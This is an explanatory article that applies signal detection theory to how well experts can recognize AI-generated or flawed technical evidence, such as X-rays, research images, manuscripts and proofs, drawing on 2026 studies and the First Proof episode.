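# How reliably experts can verify AI-generated technical evidence

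## What experts are asked to judge and how their judgment is scored

In expert verification, a specialist checks AI-generated technical evidence before other people rely on it. Technical evidence is any image, dataset, document, program or proof offered in support of a technical claim. The specialist is often the last check, so any bad material they miss goes on to patients, users or later papers. Researchers measure how much reviewers miss using signal detection theory, a statistical framework from the psychology of perception. Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, it separately measures how well a reviewer can tell good items from bad ones and how readily the reviewer flags items as bad.

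In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems a test that depended on expert checking. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, and they kept the solutions encrypted until February 13. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its proof attempts the next day. Question 2, from representation theory, asks whether one function can always make a certain family of integrals finite and nonzero. OpenAI's staff at first thought the model's proof was likely correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company believed by February 20 that the proof was wrong, after the First Proof team published its commentary and other mathematicians responded. Based on expert feedback, it still gave five of the other attempts a high chance of being correct, and several more remained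 under review.

### Origin and correctness

The mathematicians in that episode made a correctness judgment, a verdict on whether an item is sound, without needing to ask who wrote the proof. An origin judgment is a verdict on whether AI made the item. These are separate judgments, though people often confuse them. Detecting AI involvement in a document doesn't settle whether to believe it, because both AI-made and human-made items can be sound or unsound.

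*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several AI-generated results that are sound. In one, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In another, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when polynomial maps are reversible. Others verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

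Other AI-made items are flawed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of a sign error. According to the article, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

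Human work can also be sound or flawed. The First Proof mathematicians' own solutions, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, are sound. A flawed example is the meta-analysis described in Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Researchers combined 51 earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' performance. Springer Nature retracted the paper in April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The paper was about AI, but by Computing's account the researchers did the analysis themselves.

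A reviewer may also judge whether evidence is AI-generated when they need to judge whether its claim is true. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster with severe damage. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the line, which delayed 32 services. Recognizing the picture as AI-generated would have removed the reason for alarm, but it would not have established that the bridge was safe. A genuine photograph of a different damaged bridge would have passed a check for AI generation and misled the operator just as badly.

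The two judgments also differ in how anyone knows the right answer. An experimenter who generates half the images in a test knows the origin of every one. For correctness, somebody has to decide. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that a research question can have several valid proofs or several valid counterexamples, so a grader cannot simply compare an answer with a key, and they concluded that a human expert had to do the grading. (Machine-checked proofs have since taken over part of that job.)

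Even then, "sound" needs a cut-off. The First Proof team counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, much as journals accept papers with minor revisions, and Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a way to study human oversight of AI, and it raises the same difficulty with unfair outputs. Researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can score anyone's ability to notice a breach of it. Without an agreed cut-off, two reviewers can find the same gap in a proof, understand it equally well, and return opposite verdicts, and one of them will appear to have made an error.

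### Four outcomes and a threshold

Scoring starts with choosing a target, the kind of item a reviewer should flag. The target is an AI-made item when reviewers judge origin and a flawed item when they judge correctness. Flagging a target is a hit, and passing one is a miss, as in OpenAI's first verdict on question 2. Flagging a non-target is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection.

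Two rates summarize these four counts. The hit rate is the share of targets that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theorists use "sensitivity" for a different quantity, which is what the word means from here on.

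The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is a target. For a radiologist, this might be how odd a shadow looks, and for a mathematician, how doubtful a step seems. The amount varies from item to item, because a flawed proof can look more convincing than a sound one and a reviewer's attention drifts. Over many items, the amounts for targets and non-targets form two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, with the one for targets higher on the scale. The reviewer picks a threshold and flags every item above it.

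Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example in which non-targets have a mean score of 0 and targets a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who flags everything above a threshold of 0.5 flags 93% of targets (hits) and 31% of non-targets (false alarms). Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers false alarms to about 7%, but it also lowers hits to about 69%. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once; that requires less overlap between the two distributions.

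Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Nobody can observe the evidence inside a reviewer's head, but both quantities follow from the two observable rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the area under it to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The reverse conversion, from a point to a share, is written Φ. Spreadsheets have functions for both.

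The formulas for d′ and c follow from placing the average of the non-targets at 0, the average of the targets at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of non-targets above k is Φ(−k), so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The share of targets above k is Φ(d′ − k), so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first z-score from the second leaves d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell targets from non-targets. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer is eager to. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

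Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested an origin judgment in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They placed undisclosed AI agents in small text-based discussion groups, then asked the human participants, who were lay people, which of their teammates were AI. The participants flagged 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.117, with a margin of error that includes zero, and a c of about 0.54, which indicates a clear reluctance to say "AI".

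The value of c depends partly on how "not sure" answers are scored. About one answer in six was "not sure", and the published rates count those answers as not flagging. Leaving them out lowers c to about 0.37 and barely changes d′. Yan and colleagues describe the bias with an older index, β, which is 1 for an unbiased reviewer. Their value of 1.065 doesn't show that the bias is negligible, because when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 almost wherever the threshold lies. Stanislaw and Todorov give this dependence on d′ as a reason to prefer c.

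### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It depends on both sensitivity and response bias, so two different reviewers can have the same accuracy. Suppose each reads 200 items, 100 of them flawed.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged, of 100 | 75 | 55 |
| Sound items flagged, of 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.77 |
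| c | 0 | 0.76 |

B separates flawed items from sound ones better than A does but is much more reluctant to flag items, so the two reviewers need different help. B would become more accurate by flagging more. With the threshold at the midpoint, B would catch 81% of flawed items at a false-alarm rate of 19%, for an accuracy of 81%. A is already at the midpoint and can only improve by getting better at telling the items apart. If the organization could not tolerate a false-alarm rate above 5%, A would catch 38% of the flawed items and B would catch 55%. The even split between flawed and sound items also makes accuracy look like a better measure than it is. When flaws are rare, a reviewer who never flags anything is right nearly all the time, and reviewers also shift their thresholds.

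In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the disagreement partly to differences in response bias. Radiologists were then told to read every image twice, first with a low threshold for flagging and then, for the images they had flagged, with a high one. Factory inspectors also often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has changed. Remedies for a changed threshold would not work if the cause were poor eyesight or inattention.

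AI assistance can shift a threshold without visibly affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 lay participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from GPT-4, which the experimenters had arranged to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was lower among assisted participants than among those who worked alone: by 0.19 for those who saw only a recommendation, and by 0.34 for those who also saw an explanation. The assisted participants therefore needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Word puzzles are very different from pathology slides, so the result is better evidence that such a shift can happen than of how large it would be among specialists.

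### The ROC curve and forced choice

A reviewer with a fixed d′ has a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It runs from the strictest threshold, where the reviewer flags nothing and both rates are zero, to the loosest, where the reviewer flags everything and both are 100%. If the reviewer cannot tell the items apart, the curve is a straight diagonal between those two points. A better reviewer's curve bows up toward the corner where hits are 100% and false alarms are zero. The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity independently of any one threshold, and ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

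Researchers can get the curve without repeating a test at different thresholds by asking for graded answers. If a reviewer rates each item from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely flawed), researchers can first count every rating above 1 as a flag, then every rating above 2, and so on, which yields five pairs of rates. Kamali and colleagues collected answers that could be used this way. They asked 32 intelligence analysts to call each image real or AI-generated and then give their confidence on a five-point scale, which makes ten grades and up to nine points on a curve. Joining the points with straight lines underestimates the area under the curve, so researchers usually fit a smooth curve instead. How far to trust an expert's stated confidence in a single verdict is a separate question.

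The area has a second meaning that makes it easier to grasp. Show a reviewer one target and one non-target together and ask which is the target. This is a forced choice, and the share of correct answers should equal the area under the ROC curve. With normal distributions of equal spread it is

forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 arises because the reviewer compares two uncertain impressions. The reviewer picks the item with more evidence, and so answers correctly whenever the target's evidence exceeds the non-target's. The difference between the two has a mean of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1, the sum of the two variances. Its standard deviation is therefore √2, and the chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 2, this is 92%. Reviewers A and B from the table would score about 83% and 89%.

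A forced choice requires no threshold, because the reviewer only compares two items. As long as the reviewer has no habit of favoring, say, the image on the left, the score measures sensitivity alone. But the score is also higher than the same reviewer would get in ordinary review, where few people who check evidence for a living have a matching genuine item to compare with the doubtful one. A reviewer who scores 92% on pairs would be right only 84% of the time when judging items one by one, even with the best threshold. Anyone comparing studies should therefore convert forced-choice results to d′ first.

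### What the model assumes

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of item and that the two distributions have the same standard deviation. If either assumption fails, d′ changes when the threshold does, even though it is meant to be independent of the threshold.

The assumption of equal spread is the more doubtful one. Flawed items may well vary more than sound ones, since AI errors range from the absurd to the nearly invisible. Suppose the targets average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the non-targets still average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 would then get a calculated d′ of 1.5, and the same reviewer with a threshold of 2 would get 2.0. Unequal spread could also explain the difference between reviewers A and B. If the evidence from flawed items spread about 1.77 times as widely as the evidence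 from sound ones, both reviewers would lie on the same ROC curve, and B's apparent advantage would come entirely from the stricter threshold.

An analyst can check for unequal spread using graded answers, but not using a single pair of rates. Once converted to z values, the points of the ROC curve should fall on a straight line whose slope equals the standard deviation of the non-targets divided by that of the targets. A slope near 1 supports the simple formula, but a slope well away from 1 is a reason to report the area under the fitted curve instead, since its calculation allows for unequal spread.

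When a reviewer makes no false alarms or misses nothing, d′ has no usable value, because the z value of 0 is minus infinity and that of 1 is plus infinity. The most common correction, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of targets for the hit rate and non-targets for the false-alarm rate. Another, which they call loglinear, adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind, whether or not any rate is extreme. It seems to introduce less error. A reviewer who flags 18 of 20 flawed items and none of 20 sound ones has a d′ of 3.24 by the first method and 3.16 by the second. The small number of items matters more here than the choice of method. If the reviewer had the same 90% hit rate but correctly passed 100 sound items, the first method would give 3.86.

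Combining several readers' answers before calculating the rates also avoids zeros, but it can distort d′ more. For example, two readers might both have a d′ of 2, with one cautious (c = 1) and the other quick to flag (c = −1). The cautious reader has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the quick one has rates of 98% and 50%. Averaging these gives 74% and 26%, which correspond to a d′ of 1.28, well below either reader's own. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only readers with comparable sensitivity and bias.

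The usual alternative to pooling answers is to calculate d′ for each person and average the results, but this needs enough items per person. Yan and colleagues got a d′ of 0.117 from the pooled answers and an average of −0.012 across individuals. Each participant judged only two teammates, so most individual rates were bound to be 0 or 1, and the individual figures depend heavily on how the analysis corrected for those rates. Both results were still close to chance.

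### Proofs with one decisive error

Signal detection theory suits judgments in which suspicion builds gradually, as it may when a reader looks over a scan. A proof may instead have dozens of correct pages and fail at a single line, as with the wrong sign in OpenAI's October manuscripts, and a reader either finds that line or misses it.

Proofs with a single error are common enough to matter. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of AI-written proofs from First Proof's second round, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. The benchmark excludes one of the four AI systems, whose proofs contained many errors each, and every proof on which the referees disagreed. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 3 are correct and 13 are flawed, with 24 errors among them. That is fewer than two errors per flawed proof, so at least two proofs must contain exactly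 one. The number of errors in a proof affects the hit rate. If a reader has an even chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the reader will catch half of the proofs with one error and three quarters of those with two.

A d′ from this kind of reading can be misleading. A reader who finds the error in 60% of flawed proofs and passes everything else has a false-alarm rate of zero, so d′ depends on the repair described above. It is 2.21 if the test included 20 sound proofs and 2.83 if it included 100. A second reader might find errors exactly as often but also reject, out of general distrust of AI, one in five of the proofs where they found no error. This reader's hit rate rises to 68%, the false-alarm rate is 20%, and d′ is 1.31. All three d′ values describe the same ability to find errors. The ROC curve for such readers is a straight line starting at a 60% hit rate with no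 false alarms, whereas the formula assumes a smooth arc.

Actual refereeing probably lies between the two pictures. Mathematicians often choose where to look based on a vague unease, and referees do raise false alarms when they misread a correct step. For proofs and code, it is therefore safer to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside any d′, and to record which error the reader found. Without that record, a reader who rejects a flawed proof after mistaking a correct step for an error gets credit for a hit. The First Proof benchmark matches each error that an AI verifier reports against the referees' list, and a test of human readers could do the same.

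## Can experts tell that scientific images and documents are AI-generated?

Experts recognize AI-generated medical scans more often than chance but still miss many of them, and one study of research figures found no ability to recognize AI-generated ones. For documents, most studies suggest a weak ability, though many are too small to distinguish it from chance. All these studies test whether readers can tell that something is AI-generated, so a reader who scores well may still be poor at finding errors.

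### X-rays

In March 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a test of 17 radiologists from six countries by Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and colleagues. The radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, they first assessed the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave a diagnosis for each, without knowing the purpose of the study. OpenAI's GPT-4o model had generated 77 of these. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported that AI-generated images were present. The researchers then told everyone, and the radiologists sorted the images into real and synthetic with a mean accuracy of 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%). On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator built at Stanford,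 mean accuracy was 70% (62% to 78%).

The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed AI-generated images unprompted, though it is easy to mistake for the share of images they classified correctly. RSNA, the society that owns the journal, wrote in its press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images". Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, wrote that only 41% of radiologists "spotted" the generated X-rays. As Blum (2026) explains in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, the researchers asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual, so noticing one odd picture among the 77 fakes could be enough. Nobody asked the same question about a set of purely genuine X-rays, so we don't know how many radiologists would have suspected AI there too. With only 17 radiologists,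 the true share could also be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. Still, many radiologists evidently don't think of AI unless someone raises it. Blum reports that 76% of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

The press release also mistakenly gives 62% to 78% as the range of radiologists' accuracy on the RoentGen images. In the abstract, those numbers are the limits of the confidence interval around the mean. Individual radiologists' accuracy probably varied more widely than that.

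An accuracy of 75% on an even mix of real and synthetic images corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 if the readers favored neither answer. Hall quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. With that hit rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate must have been about 30% to produce the overall accuracy of 74.8% that Hall reports. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.2, a slight bias toward answering "AI". Individual accuracy on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%, equivalent to a d′ of 0.4 to 2.8 for unbiased readers, and years of experience did not explain the difference.

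Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer generators. They took 320 real chest X-rays that showed one of four conditions, and had an OpenAI model and a Google model each make two imitations of every one. For one imitation, the model received only a text description of the patient and the findings. For the other, it also received a normal X-ray from someone of the same sex and similar age, and had to add the disease to it. Four radiologists then judged all 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time. They flagged 45.0% of the synthetic images and 7.6% of the real ones, so

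d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.076) = −0.12 + 1.43 = 1.31

c = −½ (−0.12 − 1.43) = 0.78

The two groups of radiologists were about equally good at telling synthetic images from real ones, even though Wang's caught only 45% of the synthetic images and Tordjman's had an accuracy of 75%. Wang's radiologists were more reluctant to flag images as synthetic. If Tordjman's had been equally reluctant, they would have caught about 46% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged about 7% of the real ones. The cause of the difference is unclear, but Wang and colleagues showed each image with a radiological finding that fitted it, which may have reassured the radiologists. Accuracy is not a useful measure of skill in Wang's study because 80% of the images were synthetic. The radiologists were right 54.5% of the time, whereas calling every image synthetic would have scored 80%.

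For the same reason, a low hit rate alone is weak evidence that people can't tell AI-generated images from real ones. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* reports that dentists, dental students and lay people each identified fewer than half of the AI-generated clinical images. Wang's radiologists also identified fewer than half of the AI-generated images they saw, yet their d′ was well above zero.

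### Starting from a real image

The radiologists in Wang's study flagged 56.1% of the images that the models made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. The real images, and therefore the 7.6% false-alarm rate, are the same for both, so d′ falls from 1.59 to 1.02. A generator working from text has to invent the ribs, the grain and the shading as well as the disease. One that starts from a scan can leave most of the picture alone. The drop occurred with both models and all four conditions:

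| How the image was made | Flagged as synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Google model, text only | 63.5% | 1.78 |
| OpenAI model, text only | 48.7% | 1.40 |
| Google model, real X-ray plus text | 37.8% | 1.12 |
| OpenAI model, real X-ray plus text | 30.2% | 0.91 |

Detection also varied by disease. The radiologists recognized 55.2% of the AI-generated images that showed a collapsed lung, where the generator has to draw a fine line at the lung's edge, and 39.1% of those that showed pneumonia.

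These rates pool four radiologists whose results varied widely. They caught 51%, 43%, 30% and 12% of the fakes that started from a real scan, judging by how many missed fakes Wang and colleagues later showed each of them again beside a genuine X-ray. Pooling results that vary this much can make d′ lower than the radiologists' individual values. The pooled rates also don't show whether the radiologist who caught 12% was worse at telling fakes from real X-rays or needed more evidence before calling an image fake.

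Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested real research images that AI had edited to reverse their results. The images were photographs of tumors grown under the skin of laboratory animals, and western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. The team took 52 published images and told ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, to keep the background and reverse the protein trend. Then 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers familiar with these kinds of image, judged the originals and the altered versions. These reviewers flagged 38.5% of both the altered and the authentic images, which gives a d′ of zero and a c of 0.3.

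This study has enough data to support its finding of chance performance for its own set of images, unlike many studies that report the same result. Mean accuracy was 50.5%, and the spread between reviewers implies a margin of error of about 3 points, so a true average above 54%, or a d′ above 0.2, would be hard to reconcile with the result. Reviewers differed in how readily they flagged images as fake. Their hit rates had a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with only 7 points for their accuracy, because those who flagged more fakes also flagged more authentic images.

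Part of the difference from the X-ray studies comes from how the researchers chose the forgeries. Luo and colleagues needed an average of five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, whereas Wang and colleagues kept one image for each case, model and method. Luo's test is closer to real fraud, because someone committing fraud would also keep only the best attempt. It is less informative about images that enter a dataset or teaching file unselected. The sample is also narrow, with two kinds of picture from 16 published studies, and blots contain no anatomy that a generator could get wrong.

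### Polyps and nanomaterials

Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026) tested many more readers on fewer images in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*. They trained a generator on over 40 million frames of colonoscopy video, then asked 53 endoscopists from 14 countries to judge 20 real and 20 generated polyp images. The endoscopists flagged 66% of the generated images and 20% of the real ones as generated, which gives a d′ of 1.25 and a c of 0.2. Several said they were mostly guessing and relied on small cues such as reflections and blur. They did considerably better than chance, so readers' feeling that they are guessing is poor evidence that they can't tell the images apart.

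In an earlier study described by Sodmann and colleagues, four experts judged 25 real and 25 synthetic images of sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that differs from the usual kind in shape, color and surface. The experts identified 47% of the synthetic images and had an overall accuracy of 63%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate (real images judged synthetic) of 21% and a d′ of about 0.7.

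Mixing several generators in one test can distort its results. In another earlier study, two readers accepted 90% and 82% of one model's polyp images as real, but the test also included images from two less convincing models. Sodmann and colleagues suspect that the good fakes looked real beside the bad ones, and they used a single generator to avoid this. Wang's mixed set has the same weakness. Comparing d′ instead of hit rates helps if the obvious fakes only make readers stricter.

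| Study | Images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman and colleagues | X-rays by GPT-4o | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | chest X-rays from text | 56.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | chest X-rays from a real scan | 34.0% | 7.6% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sodmann and colleagues | polyps | 66% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | altered blots and tumor photographs | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 | 0.3 |

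A 2025 survey of 250 scientists by Nadiia Davydiuk and colleagues, published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, is harder to place in this table. It concerned microscope images of nanomaterials, whose structures are too small to see with an ordinary light microscope. According to Chemistry World, the idea arose when Davydiuk, a PhD researcher, showed AI-generated images to her group leader, Quinn Besford, and neither he nor a colleague could tell them from real ones. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports that the experts surveyed were 40% to 51% accurate, which it describes as indistinguishable from chance.

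Whether that is right depends on which answers the participants could give. The University of Hamburg (2025) reports that each participant saw either a real image or an AI-generated version of it, and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure". According to a caption in Chemistry World, the scientists looked at six pairs of real and fake images. The two descriptions are consistent if the researchers prepared six pairs and showed each person one image from each. The Hamburg account is the better guide because it is more specific and comes from a co-author's institution.

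An "unsure" option lowers the score expected from guessing. If a share u of the answers are "unsure" and everyone else guesses, the share of correct answers is (1 − u)/2. If one answer in five is "unsure", guessing would give 40% correct, the bottom of the reported range. With the same share of "unsure" answers, 51% correct, the top of the range, would mean that 64% of the people who chose an answer were right. Without the option, 40% would be below chance, about three standard errors under 50% for 250 people choosing between two answers. The survey shows that scientists often fail to recognize these images, but it can't establish that they have no ability to do so, and d′ can't be calculated from the overall percentages.

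### Documents

When ChatGPT was new, expert reviewers had some success telling its scientific abstracts from genuine ones. AuntMinnie's *Is ChapGPT a double-edged sword?* describes a December 2022 test by a Northwestern University team in which blinded reviewers flagged as AI-generated 68% of the abstracts ChatGPT had made up and 14% of the genuine ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.5, similar to the results for X-rays.

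More recent studies found lower accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI-generated text, images or voices. Among those who read technical text, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts 54% of the time. Eight peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI-generated abstracts from human ones. In a study of academic German, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI-generated excerpts and 64% of the human ones. Their false-alarm rate was therefore 36%, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.1.

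Ramos concludes that people in general are not reliably better than chance at recognizing AI-generated content, partly because of a plot of 34 accuracy estimates with their confidence intervals. Only eight of the intervals lie wholly above 50%, and none of those eight concerns technical text such as reports, application statements and manuscripts. But the intervals use the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had judged a single item. This makes them too wide, because a rater's score varies much less when it averages many judgments. A rater who guesses on one item scores either 0% or 100%, while one who guesses on 25 items will usually score between 30% and 70%.

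Under this method, n raters need an average accuracy above 0.5 + 0.98/√n before the interval excludes chance. That sets a very high bar for small groups of experts:

| Readers and documents in Ramos's review | Raters | Reported accuracy | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions raters, physical therapy statements | 2 | 97% and 99% | over 100% |
| Medical professionals, spine MRI reports | 5 | 78% | 94% |
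| Admissions readers, medical school essays | 17 | 56% | 74% |
| Surgeons, full-length manuscripts | 20 | 54% | 72% |
| Lecturers, academic excerpts | 63 | 57% of AI, 64% of human | 62% |

No pair of raters could pass this test for beating chance, even with a perfect score. So the two raters who recognized AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and agreed with each other almost every time, count as not having beaten chance.

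Counting every judgment as independent would be the opposite mistake, because one reader's judgments all reflect that reader's habits, and everyone's judgments of one manuscript depend on how convincing it is. A sound analysis allows for both, for instance with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much readers and items vary. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled answers are not independent and recommend such a model.

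The review suggests that experts are weak at recognizing AI-written technical text, though their accuracy varies widely between tasks. For personal statements, manuscripts and essays, Ramos calculates a weighted average accuracy of 58%. If the items were evenly split between AI and human text and the raters were unbiased, that corresponds to a d′ of 0.4, much lower than for X-rays. The average covers few studies, and the search may have missed others, since Ramos screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records in one database.

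Small studies can also miss a real ability to spot synthetic images. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment* had two clinical experts each judge 20 images of the inner eyelid, half of them synthetic. They got 50% and 60% right, and the paper concludes that neither could reliably tell the images apart. But the higher score, 12 out of 20, is compatible with a true accuracy from 39% to 78%, a range that includes the average radiologist's accuracy in Tordjman's study.

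### When experts misread a cue

In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) gave 16 software experts three designs for the application programming interface (API) of the same children's social media platform. An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Professional engineers had written two of the designs, and a version of GPT-4o trained on Google's API design rules had produced the third. The experts rated the designs without knowing their origin, then had to say which one came from AI. Three of the 16 (19%) chose correctly.

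Ahmad and colleagues overstate this result by calling it significantly below chance. With three specifications to choose from, guessing would produce about five correct answers out of 16 on average, and three or fewer about 17% of the time. All the experts also judged the same AI-generated specification, so even a clear result could reflect something peculiar to that document.

Many of the experts who chose wrongly took the AI specification's systematic consistency and coverage of unusual cases as signs of an experienced human. One thought that the attention to detail "felt very deliberate". The few who chose correctly noticed much the same qualities but took them as signs of AI, describing the design as "too elegant" or "algorithmically perfect".

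Reviewers who misread a cue can score below chance. Suppose AI-generated specifications are more consistent than human ones by one standard deviation on average, and a reviewer believes that consistency indicates a human author. The AI-made items will seem less suspicious than the human ones, and d′ will be −1. Asked to pick the AI-made item from a pair containing one of each, this reviewer would be right only 24% of the time. A reviewer who interpreted the same difference correctly would be right 76% of the time, and one who saw no difference would be right 50% of the time. A score well below 50% is therefore evidence that the items differ visibly.

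Something similar may have happened in a translation study that Ramos includes. Twenty university instructors tried to identify machine translations from English into Arabic and were right 28% of the time, which the original study found significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. If the instructors expected machines to write awkwardly, fluent translations would have looked human to them.

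Unusual perfection can be a useful cue if the reader knows that it suggests an image is synthetic. Tordjman warned that synthetic X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines, according to RSNA. This cue may stop working, though, because later generators can add the missing irregularities.

### The limit for any judge

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that how closely generated items resemble real ones limits how well even an ideal judge can tell them apart. They wrote about text, but the theorem holds for any two kinds of item and for people as well as software.

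Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of AI-made and genuine items differ. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the event is that a reviewer would flag an item, the two probabilities are the hit rate among AI-made items and the false-alarm rate among genuine ones. The hit rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, whatever rule the reviewer follows.

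That limits the whole ROC curve. The best conceivable curve starts at a hit rate of TV with no false alarms, then rises in step with the false-alarm rate until it reaches 100%. The area above it is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the full square gives the bound, in the form that *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) also uses:

area under the ROC curve ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

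If the total variation distance between real and AI-made items is 0.2, the area under the ROC curve is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A reviewer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would catch at most 25% of the AI-made items. More training or care would not raise this limit, because the items don't contain the information needed to do better.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes the best possible judge, who knows both the human and AI distributions and flags an item when it is sufficiently more probable under the AI's. The paper states that this judge always reaches the upper bound on the area under the ROC curve, but that is true only for special distributions. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, and the best area is 0.64, below the bound of 0.68.

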